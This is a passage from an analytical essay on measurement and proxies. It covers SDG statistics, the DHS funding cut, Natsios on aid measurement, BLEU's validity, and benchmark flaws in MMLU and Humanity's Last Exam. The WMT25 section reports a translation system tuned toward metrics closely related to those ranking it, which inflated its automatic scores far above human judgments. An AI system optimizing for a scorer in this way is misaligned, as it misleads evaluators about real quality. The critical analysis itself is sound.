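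Jerven's warning applies even more to new indicators. If an office with a few dozen trained staff has to report on 230 topics, it may do all of them badly. The expert group's review found some evidence for this, concluding that pressure to report often led offices to put volume and compliance ahead of quality, and that many offices' workloads grew while their budgets stagnated or shrank.

Modelled estimates can also hide how little data they are based on. International agencies often adjust national figures or fill gaps with a model so that countries can be compared. Many national statistical offices told reviewers that they could not see how agencies had changed their data, and some disputes delayed publication. Modelling is often the best way to use limited data, and good estimates come with a margin of error. But people who read country rankings seldom look at the margins, and a modelled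 figure can make a new survey seem unnecessary.

The third argument is cost. In 2014 Jerven estimated that proper monitoring of the Millennium goals would have cost $27 billion, or about $1.5 billion for each of the 18 original targets. At that price, monitoring the 169 SDG targets would cost about $254 billion, or roughly $17 billion a year over 15 years. Other estimates were much lower. One from 2015 was $1 billion a year, and another was $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year for the Tier I and Tier II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries. Jerven's figure is probably too high, because it assumes that each added target costs as much as the average one. A household survey has large fixed costs for drawing the sample, training interviewers and visiting homes, so an extra question adds little to the total, though a long interview tires people and may make their answers worse.

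But even the lower estimates exceeded the new money available. The United Nations' *Funding data and statistics* (2025) reports that annual international support for statistics in poorer countries rose by $289 million after inflation, from $586 million in 2015 to $875 million in 2022. According to the expert group's review, the extra funding countries had expected largely did not arrive.

India deliberately cut the number of core indicators reported in its latest National Family Health Survey from 131 to 101, though the survey covered nearly 679,000 households. Devpolicy Blog's *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (2026) defends the cut on the grounds that planners can combine a smaller survey with specialised data from elsewhere. This is reasonable where those other data exist, but in a country with only one national survey, a dropped question usually has no replacement.

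A shorter list could also let countries report selectively, avoiding sensitive subjects or those where they perform badly. The expert group warns of this risk, though it favours a smaller set of indicators in future. Gaps in the data on violence and corruption, for example, remain partly because these subjects are hard to measure and partly because some officials would prefer not to know about them.

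### The case for seeking better sources

People who favour longer lists reply that data are scarce partly because nobody has asked for them. A government has little reason to fund a survey on a subject that appears in no agreement. An official indicator gives statisticians a reason to develop a method and gives campaigners something to demand. The best evidence for this view comes from the SDGs, where the share of indicators with good data coverage rose from one third in 2016 to almost 70 percent in 2025, and the global database grew about tenfold, to more than 3 million records. Civil society groups helped to get conflict deaths onto the list, and an international method for counting them followed.

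It is unclear how much of this the goals caused. Mobile phones and satellite images made data cheaper to collect over the same period, and some countries would have improved their statistics anyway. Still, it seems unlikely that so many agencies would have written methods for 83 unmeasured indicators within about four years if the UN had waited for the methods before adopting the indicators. Demand seems to have produced methods much more readily than regular data, because a small team of experts can write a method, while regular data require every country to keep paying interviewers.

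The other argument for collecting at least some data is that people who know very little can learn a lot from a few observations. Douglas Hubbard, an American management consultant, popularised this idea in *How to Measure Anything* (2007) with his "rule of five". Under this rule, there is a 93.75 percent chance that the median of a population lies between the smallest and largest of five values chosen at random from it.

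The proof needs only coin tosses. By definition, half the population lies above the median, so each random draw has a one-in-two chance of being above it. The five values miss the median only if all of them fall on the same side. The chance that all five are above it is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

and the chance that all five are below it is the same. Together these come to 1/16, or 6.25 percent, which leaves 93.75 percent.

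Suppose a health ministry does not know how long people take to reach a clinic. It picks five households at random and gets answers of 20, 35, 50, 90 and 240 minutes. It can be fairly confident that the median journey takes between 20 and 240 minutes. This range is wide, but it rules out the belief that most people live ten minutes away. With eight households, the ministry could discard the smallest and largest answers and still have a 93 percent chance that the remaining range contains the median.

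The rule works for any shape of distribution, but it assumes that the draws are random and independent and that the answers are accurate. If several households share the median value, the chance is a little higher than 93.75 percent. In a poor country, randomness is the hardest condition to meet, because the ministry needs a list of households or at least a recent map of where people live, which usually comes from a census. If its staff instead visit five villages near a paved road, the calculation no longer holds, and visiting fifty such villages would not remove the bias (see "What makes a measure easy to score, and why that decides the choice").

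The rule also concerns the median, which doesn't help measure rare events such as maternal deaths, because the mother survives in the median birth. If 500 women die per 100,000 births, the chance that five random births include even one death is about 2.5 percent. A survey would need about 600 births with no deaths to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the ratio was below 500. Hubbard's argument is therefore much stronger for questions such as travel time than for maternal mortality, which requires large, expensive samples.

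Hubbard claims more broadly that organisations spend most of their measurement effort on the things that would inform them least, a pattern he calls the measurement inversion. He bases this on decision models that his firm built for clients, in which he calculated how much each uncertain quantity was worth knowing. Companies had often estimated the cost of a computer project in detail while ignoring the chance that they would cancel it or that nobody would use the result.

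Invented figures can illustrate the calculation. A ministry is considering spending $10 million on new clinics. The clinics will bring benefits worth $30 million if distance is what keeps women from giving birth in a clinic, and none if the obstacle is something else, such as fees. The ministry thinks the two are equally likely. If it builds without finding out, its expected gain is $15 million in benefits minus the $10 million cost, or $5 million. If it finds out first, it will build only when distance is the obstacle, so its expected gain is half of $20 million, or $10 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 million for the answer. The ministry will certainly have an estimate of the building cost, but learning whether the clinics will cost $9 million or $11 million is worth nothing to this decision, because it would build in either case.

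This explains how an inversion can arise, but Hubbard's evidence does not show that it is general. His cases come from clients who hired him, presumably because they faced unusually uncertain decisions. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Once an organisation has measured something well, little uncertainty remains, so measuring it further is worth little. Even an organisation that had spent its measurement budget perfectly would therefore seem to show the inversion if someone checked afterwards.

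Development data give mixed support to Hubbard's claim that people tend to measure least what would be most valuable to know. Death registration tends to be weakest in the countries where most deaths are preventable, which fits the claim. But health is one of the better covered SDGs, and many of the aid decisions that statistics could improve are about health. Whether data on thinly covered goals, such as climate or justice, would be more valuable depends on which decisions the data would change, and nobody seems to have calculated that for the SDG indicators as a whole.

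### Natsios and the programmes that are easy to count

The choice of measures can also affect what governments pay for. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID) from 2001 to 2006, argued this in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), an essay that many aid workers still cite. He blames a "counter-bureaucracy" of auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that wanted quick, countable results. He accuses it of "Obsessive Measurement Disorder", the belief that counting everything in government programmes will lead to better policy and management. His central principle is that, among aid programmes, "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable".

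Natsios divides USAID's work into delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and persuading governments to reform. An aid agency can count the children it has vaccinated. If it trains a health ministry to vaccinate children instead, the results take longer and depend on people the agency does not control, but the ministry may still be doing the work after the aid ends. Natsios cites the budget as evidence that the United States favours work that is easier to measure. Health programmes rose from about 6 percent of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan.

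Many people who have worked in the field recognise what the essay describes. The Foreign Service Journal's *A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021) recommended it to a new administration and said that USAID officers soon learn its central principle from experience. But the budget shares are weak evidence that measurement drove the spending. Much of the later increase in health aid paid for the American response to AIDS, which was killing about two million people a year. Natsios himself also thinks politics played a part, because no one lobbies against fighting disease, whereas some farmers and environmentalists oppose agricultural aid, and governance reform threatens powerful people in the countries that receive it.

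Natsios's best example also fits his principle poorly. After 2001, USAID and other donors built a network of clinics across Afghanistan. His staff warned him that measurable results would take six or seven years, and by 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 percent. The programme built an institution and its results were measurable, so the difficulty was how long they took to appear. This supports longer deadlines, which an agency could adopt without giving up measurement. Natsios also says there is empirical evidence that governance programmes work, but such evidence could not exist if nobody could measure their effects.

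Another reply is that aid can be worthwhile without transforming a country. A vaccine that saves a child's life does a great deal of good even if the health ministry is run no better than before. Health results are also sometimes harder to measure than Natsios suggests. He lists maternal mortality among the outcomes that can be measured accurately, but many of the countries that receive the aid do not record it. An agency can more easily count the midwives it has trained.

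Later research supports a narrower version of his argument. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig compared more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. He found that agencies that gave field staff more freedom did better in unpredictable places, while tight control from headquarters suited work such as road building, where outsiders can check the result. His findings suggest that managing every programme by its numbers harms those whose numbers are a poor measure of success, though they do not show that measurable programmes achieve less.

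### What happened to the Demographic and Health Surveys

USAID also paid for much of the data in this dispute. From 1984 it was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which are interviews with large national samples of households in poorer countries, held roughly every five years. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, they focus on the health and mortality of mothers and children and have covered more than 90 countries. Their results helped fill the data gaps that had been a problem for the Millennium goals.

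In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract that funded the Demographic and Health Surveys. The contract, with ICF, the American company that runs the programme, was due to last until 2029, and more than two dozen surveys stopped, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* lists 18 countries whose latest round was disrupted, including Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Four of the surveys were nearly complete.

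The UN had used DHS data for 39 SDG indicators, about one in six. For two of them, on contraception and sexual violence, the surveys had supplied 70 percent of the data points since 2015. The UN relied on the surveys most for the poorest countries. In its 2024 population estimates, they provided 57 percent of the child mortality data for the least developed countries, compared with 16 percent for the world, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

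The programme has survived in a smaller form. The Gates Foundation gave it a three-year emergency grant of $39 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and six new datasets had appeared within six months. The DHS Program has kept its archive open and free, but it has no staff to moderate its user forum or support its training site. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the programme has had little success attracting other donors.

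Funding cuts affected other statistics too. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, reports on a questionnaire sent to statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 68 that replied, 45 had lost funding since January 2025. Offices that had lost funding may have been more likely to reply, or too short of staff to do so, so the share among all 130 could be higher or lower.

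The tier table will be slow to show the damage, because a country that surveys its people every five years can miss a round without an obvious gap in its record until the next figure is due. A later survey can only partly fill that gap. People can recall births and deaths in the family years afterwards, but what their children weighed in the missed year can no longer be measured.

Both sides of the dispute can cite these events. Those who favour narrow measurement can argue that a list of 234 indicators was always fragile because it depended so heavily on one foreign donor. More than 90 percent of the household surveys planned in low-income countries for 2024 and 2025 relied on outside money, compared with about 20 percent in middle- and high-income countries. Those who favour better sources can reply that the surveys were good value, since the cancelled contract cost about $47 million a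 year, a small sum compared with any estimate of the cost of monitoring the SDGs.

*In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the old programme with a cheaper one led by the surveyed countries. It criticises ICF's control over who could use the data and calls for more questions about adults past childbearing age, whom the surveys largely ignored. It also recommends making more use of censuses, hospital records and other existing sources. The plan would give countries more say over what to measure, but somebody would still need to keep the questions the same everywhere. If each country asks only what its own ministries want to know, the answers may be more useful to that country but much harder to compare with those from other countries. A UN task force is due to report in March 2027 on long-term arrangements.

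## Machine translation and the score that needed no human judge

Developers of translation software once had to pay people to read its output to learn whether a change had improved it. In 2002, researchers at IBM published a formula that let a computer score the output instead. The formula shaped the field for the next two decades. Researchers kept comparing its scores with human judgments, so it probably has the longest record of outside checks of any automatic score in AI.

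### A shared test and a referee

The US government paid for much of the early work on language technology. In 1966 an expert committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding disappeared. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, began a new round of language programmes in the 1980s, it wanted results that researchers could not exaggerate.

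*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that followed, the common task framework. Every team worked on the same task with the same data, and a program scored their systems on a held-out test of examples the teams had not seen. DARPA could then tell who was ahead without judging rival theories of language. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the agency's first benchmark, a 1987 speech-to-text test, showed that state-of-the-art AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods. This was useful for a funder to know, though it helped bring on a long slump in AI funding.

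Speech recognition was easy to score automatically because a recording has more or less one correct transcript, and a program can count the wrong, missing and extra words. A sentence can have dozens of good translations, so people had to read a system's output to judge it. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) complained that these evaluations took weeks or months and required labour that couldn't be reused, while developers were changing their systems every day. They believed this "evaluation bottleneck" was holding back many good ideas.

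### How BLEU works

BLEU stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". Professional translators translate the test sentences once, and a program then compares every system's output with these reference translations. BLEU uses the number of words and phrases that the output shares with the references as a proxy for translation quality.

The program counts *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n*, it calculates a precision, *p*ₙ, which is the fraction of *n*-grams in the machine's translation that also occur in the reference. With simple counting, the translation "the the the the the the the" would have a single-word precision of 7/7 against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", because every word in it appears in the reference. BLEU therefore counts each *n*-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference (or, if there are several references, in whichever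 one contains it most often). "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the precision drops to 2/7.

A system could still get a high precision by writing very little. To prevent this, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If *c* is the length of the machine's translation and *r* the length of the reference,

BP = 1 when *c* > *r*, and BP = *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* ≤ *r*.

The full formula is

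BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ),

where the sum runs over *n*-gram lengths from 1 to *N*, and the weights *w*ₙ add up to one. The standard version uses lengths up to four with equal weights, so that the second factor is the fourth root of *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

A version with only single words and pairs is easier to work by hand. It takes the square root of *p*₁ × *p*₂. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", three translations score as follows:

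| Translation | Matching words | Matching pairs | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat off the mat | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| a feline was sitting on the rug | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 1 | 0.22 |
| the cat | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The first translation puts the cat in the wrong place but scores more than three times as high as the second, which has nearly the right meaning. The formula leaves out meaning except when it happens to coincide with the choice of words.

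In the standard four-word version, the first two translations would both score zero. Neither shares four consecutive words with the reference, so their four-word precision is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, where the program pools its counts over hundreds of sentences before it calculates the precisions. They accepted that it would often misjudge individual sentences and expected the errors to average out. Averaging works for errors that affect all systems alike, but it would not help much with a system that regularly dropped "not", since the BLEU penalty is no larger for losing "not" than for losing "the".

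A BLEU score is also hard to interpret on its own. In the original tests, a human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two, so BLEU does not measure the percentage of a text translated correctly.

### The evidence that launched BLEU, and the evidence against it

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on Chinese news translated into English by three commercial programs and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated the translations of about 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

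These figures are less impressive than they look. The English speakers judged only whether the translations read well, without using the Chinese originals, so the 0.99 is not evidence that BLEU measures accuracy. There were also only five data points, with a wide gap between the people and the programs. A metric that gave each person a 1 and each program a 0 would have correlated at 0.95 with BLEU's scores, and therefore at about 0.9 or more with the English speakers' ratings. It is more useful evidence that BLEU ranked the three programs in the same order as the judges did, including two that were close together.

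In early follow-up work, Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations at Microsoft and found that the two correlated closely when the test data were the same or the sample was large enough. She suggested that this may be because judges who lack context or expertise resort to something like counting matching phrases.

The most influential criticism came from Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They first showed that BLEU places only weak limits on word order. If a pair of neighbouring words has no match in the references, the sentence can be cut between them and the pieces reordered without lowering its score. A translation of *k* words with *b* matching pairs can therefore be rearranged in at least (*k* − *b*)! ways without scoring lower. Their example had 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching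 pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320, versions, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken".

In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, part of a DARPA programme, the entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth by BLEU, an automatic metric. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. BLEU scores explained 14 percent of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each entry conveyed, or 87 percent when that entry was excluded. The other six entries all came from statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise their BLEU scores.

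In a second test, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial program built from hand-written grammar rules, with a statistical system they had weakened by training it on 1/64 of the data. The weakened system had a slightly higher BLEU score, but human judges thought Systran was much better. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for following changes to one system or comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing systems that worked in very different ways. They also suggested revisiting research that people had set aside because it failed to raise BLEU, such as attempts to use grammar or to work out which sense of a word the author meant.

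*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Most were respectable (0.70 or above) for comparing whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual texts and for programs that write text from data. Correlations also varied widely within translation. For German-to-English news, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013, and for English-to-German news it was −0.43 in 2009.

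Reiter compares BLEU to surrogate measures in medicine, such as judging an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood instead of by how long patients live. Doctors accept a surrogate after trials have shown that it predicts the outcome patients care about. Only one of the 34 papers compared BLEU scores for whole systems with success at a real task, and all its correlations were low or negative. He therefore supports using BLEU to weed out bad ideas during development, its original purpose, but not as the main evidence in a published paper, although many researchers were using it that way.

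### Checking the metrics every year

Machine translation had an unusual safeguard because researchers regularly checked its automatic metrics against human judgment. The Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop and is still called WMT, has run a translation contest every year since 2006. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, report that 14 teams entered the first one. The organisers scored the translations with BLEU and also asked people to rate how fluent they were and how much of the meaning they kept. From 2007 WMT held a second contest for the metrics themselves, ranking them by how well they agreed with the human judges.

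*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that these checks could mislead too. A few very bad systems could make a metric look excellent, because almost any metric scores a terrible translation below a decent one. Among 22 English–German systems in the 2019 contest, BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 to 0.81 when two outliers were removed. For another metric, YiSi-2, it fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so all of its apparent skill had come from those two systems. An outlier can also lower the correlation. In Gujarati–English, BLEU had overrated the one outlier, and removing it raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Developers usually want to compare two good systems, and the headline correlations gave little indication of how well a metric could do that.

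The human scores were another weak point. WMT had often relied on crowd workers, who are cheap but seldom trained translators. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators read whole documents and mark each error by type and severity, and collected more than 100,000 annotations for English–German and Chinese–English. In the later WMT version of this method, a minor error generally takes off one point and a major error five. The crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the experts', and some of the newer automatic metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd did. Researchers had spent years validating automatic metrics against crowd ratings, when both were cheap proxies for expert judgment. The result also fits Coughlin's suspicion about inexpert judges.

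### Systems that train on the metric

Developers of most newer metrics train a neural network on past human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. These learned metrics can recognise that "feline" and "cat" have similar meanings. But the developer of a translation system can also use one as a target, either by training the system to raise its score or by generating several drafts of each translation and submitting the one that scores highest.

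In August 2025 WMT released an automatic ranking of that year's entries. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the ranking might favour systems that choose among drafts in this way. It combined learned metrics with scores from model judges (see "Professional work judged by people and by rubrics"). A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it using a learned metric and a model judge closely related to those in the ranking. For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the organisers had no evidence that the learned metrics were reliable, so they used a count of shared words and letter sequences.

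*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports quite different results from human judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came second for translation into Czech and Russian, but its automatic scores had exaggerated its lead. The worst case was Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first on the automatic metrics but people gave it 3.2 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, well behind in the automatic ranking, got 77. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Much of the low score probably reflects this mistake, which the metrics largely failed to detect.

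Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how much this kind of tuning damages the metrics. Their main measure is how well a metric's ranking of pairs of systems matches people's, allowing for how certain each ranking is. On this measure BLEU scored 0.770 and COMET-22, a widely used learned metric, scored 0.709. When they excluded systems that were likely to have tuned to a metric, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU barely moved, at 0.769. BLEU had become more trustworthy partly because hardly anyone was still trying to raise their score on it, roughly as Goodhart's law would predict.

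Tuning does not explain why COMET-22 only matched BLEU, since learned metrics had beaten BLEU in other recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the texts were longer and harder and the languages more varied, but they consider the result unexplained. BLEU also depends heavily on good references. Its agreement with human judges was 0.15 lower in language pairs where the human reference translations were poor.

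Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a difference in BLEU has to be to be meaningful. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, a gap of 0.87 points between two systems gives 80 percent confidence that the difference is statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sentences. A gap of 3 points gives 80 percent confidence that human judges would also find a significant difference. Researchers have often treated half a point as an improvement worth reporting.

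Human judgement remains slow and uneven. Kocmi and colleagues report that marking one language pair took between about 50 and 220 hours. The correlation between different people's scores for the same translations ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. In Serbian, which has two alphabets, some judges marked every word as an error because it was in the wrong alphabet, and the scores they gave in such cases ranged from 10 to 90. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that WMT's method of comparing metrics with human judgements gives more weight to accurate meaning than to fluency, so metrics with the same leaning rank higher, and developers then build more like them.

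The organisers responded by relying more on people. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that human judges would evaluate every system in the 2026 contest. In 2025 automatic scores had decided which systems people would judge, so a good system that scored poorly might never have reached them. WMT (2026) planned to spread the judges' time by sampling more cleverly, and to remove only obviously bad outliers. In the 2026 contest for metrics, the reference translations are machine output that people have edited or a program has selected, according to the task description (WMT, 2026). This is cheaper than commissioning new translations, but it could favour systems whose output resembles that of the systems used to produce the references.

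### The case for cheap shared tests

Despite its faults, BLEU did what its inventors hoped, letting a student with one computer test an idea overnight and compare the result with the best in the world. The statistician David Donoho gives the fullest defence of this way of working in his 2024 essay *Data Science at the Singularity*. He attributes the speed of recent progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges with an agreed score. Anyone can then rerun a rival's work and build on it without asking permission or arguing about what counts as better.

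Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a less comfortable description of the same process. As Lotfi and colleagues quote him, machine learning is a "massively parallel genetic algorithm", in which thousands of people try small variations and keep whatever scores best. Recht argues that researchers fix on goals where this kind of hill climbing works and ignore the others. Donoho explains why progress is so fast where a score exists, and Recht adds that having a score also determines where progress happens. These views are compatible, and the two mostly disagree about how much hill climbing can't reach.

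The history of translation offers some support to both. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated the benchmarks until about the mid-2010s. They argue that a new approach must immediately compete with methods tuned for years to the accepted score. However, neural networks also needed computers and data that did not exist in 1997, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the benchmarks caused. Once neural systems were good enough, the same benchmarks quickly showed it. Translation research also produced the attention mechanism, which lets a network draw on the relevant words of a sentence and which underlies today's language models.

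Reiter's *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025) gives a clearer example of an ignored goal. He works on software for medical patients and often found that language models wrote things that upset them. He tried and failed to get support for a benchmark of emotional appropriateness. The reasoning seemed circular to him, since people considered the ability unimportant because it had no benchmark, and saw no need for a benchmark because the ability was unimportant.

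Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", Quanta Magazine reports. He defends them as a way to rank systems. In his view, a benchmark's absolute scores often mean little outside the benchmark, but its ranking can still hold up, and a field needs only the ranking to keep choosing the better method.

His best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and three colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress. AlexNet, the winner in 2012, dropped from about 57 percent to 44, and one of the best later systems dropped from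 about 83 to 72. But the order of the systems hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely learned the quirks of the old test over years of competition, the newer systems should have lost their advantage on the new one.

A later reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues attributed all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop to a subtle bias in how the new photographs were selected. This strengthens Hardt's argument, because a small, accidental difference between two tests can then move every score by several points without changing the ranking.

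ImageNet's contestants all trained on the same pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training data. Hardt and two colleagues showed in 2024 that unequal preparation for a test can distort comparisons between these models, and proposed giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. When they did this in their experiments, much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones disappeared. Translation contests have the same problem when only one team trains on the metric. Lavie and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of never evaluating a system with a metric that played any part in its training.

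## Examination questions with one right answer

BLEU was hard to design because a sentence can have dozens of good translations. A question with only one right answer avoids that difficulty. Its author writes the answer down once, and a program can mark any number of systems against it. But this format excludes every question to which experts would give different good answers.

The most influential benchmark of this kind was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Students collected its roughly 16,000 four-option questions, in 57 subjects, largely from practice exams and other free online material. GPT-3, then the leading language model, scored about 44 percent. By early 2025 MMLU was saturated, with the best models scoring above 90 percent. MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, did not stay useful much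 longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index in January 2026, according to the news site The Decoder.

### What an answer key lets in

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also helped organise the best-known replacement, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The centre launched it in January 2025 with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Every question in a closed-ended benchmark has a fixed answer. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes.

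In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) required questions to be original, unambiguous and impossible to answer with a quick web search, with short answers that were easy to verify. They banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a number, a name or a short expression. A model grades each answer only by comparing it with the key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

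These rules favour some kinds of knowledge. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in a hummingbird. Another, which Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) quotes, asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. The rules exclude questions such as what the myth of Jason meant to the Greeks, or which experiment a biologist should run next, though scholars spend far more of their time on such problems. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the questions, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9 percent. This imbalance is partly deliberate, because the organisers emphasised mathematics as a test of reasoning, and partly due to mathematicians agreeing on answers more readily than historians do.

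The marking also takes no account of how a model reached its answer. The organisers knew that models could be right for bad reasons, and suggested that any author who noticed this should change the question, for example by adding more options.

### Keeping only what the models got wrong

Question writers had to try each question on leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that might have been luck. The writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. The organisers and reviewers cut these to 3,000 for the launch and later to 2,500.

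The low scores at launch therefore came partly from the design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1, OpenAI's strongest model in the filter, scored 8.0. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a researcher who blogs as shash42 points out that such a filter can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of a set of questions and the designers keep only the 30 percent it got wrong. The model now scores zero. A second model that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently will score 70 percent on the remaining questions, and the field will seem to have made a huge advance.

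Real models tend to fail on the same questions, as the post accepts, so the true effect is smaller. HLE's results allow a rough check, because the organisers did not filter questions against DeepSeek R1, which was about as strong as o1. If many questions had entered the exam only because the filtering models were unlucky, R1 should have scored much higher than those models, but it scored only 8.5 percent on the text-only questions. Most of the surviving questions were apparently either hard for every model of the time or flawed.

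The second possibility matters because the filter also concentrates errors in the answer key. In an invented example, the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 submitted questions. The models solve 80 percent of the 970 sound questions, so the filter removes those and leaves 194. The models fail nearly all of the 30 faulty questions, because even a correct answer does not match the key. The exam then has about 224 questions, and its error rate has risen from 3 percent to about 13 percent.

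### Disputes over the key

Reviewers for HLE had to check that questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for biology, published an audit titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong". The organisers' own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18 percent. The figure rose to 25 percent when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, and they think this way of counting explains most of the gap between their result and FutureHouse's. For the whole exam they estimate 15.4 percent, after two audits of 200 questions each. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

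Phan and colleagues argue that a single dissenting reviewer is often wrong, because the right answer may depend on a decades-old paper or on what a contributor has seen in the laboratory. That is a fair reason to consult several reviewers. But if only the contributor has seen the evidence, nobody else can check the answer, and the question doesn't really meet the exam's own standard of being easy to verify.

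*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and so has an interest in the result. Outside experts checked each of the 2,500 questions, and the researchers compared the key with repeated attempts by several leading models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and the company's own experts settled on a final version of 1,143. They left the other 689 as uncertain. One typical faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a slower one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. In theory the answer is always, but the answer in the key was less than always, on the grounds that different computing routines on the chip can give slightly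 different results.

Many of the 1,143 repairs corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the models' results are a better guide to how many questions had their wording or answer changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text questions changed in this way and 9.95 points on all the text questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they must make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26 percent, of the total. Most other models' figures give almost the same share. Some of these repairs fixed notation or ambiguous wording, so the number of plainly wrong keys is lower, but the audit still found much more to correct than the organisers' 15.4 percent suggests.

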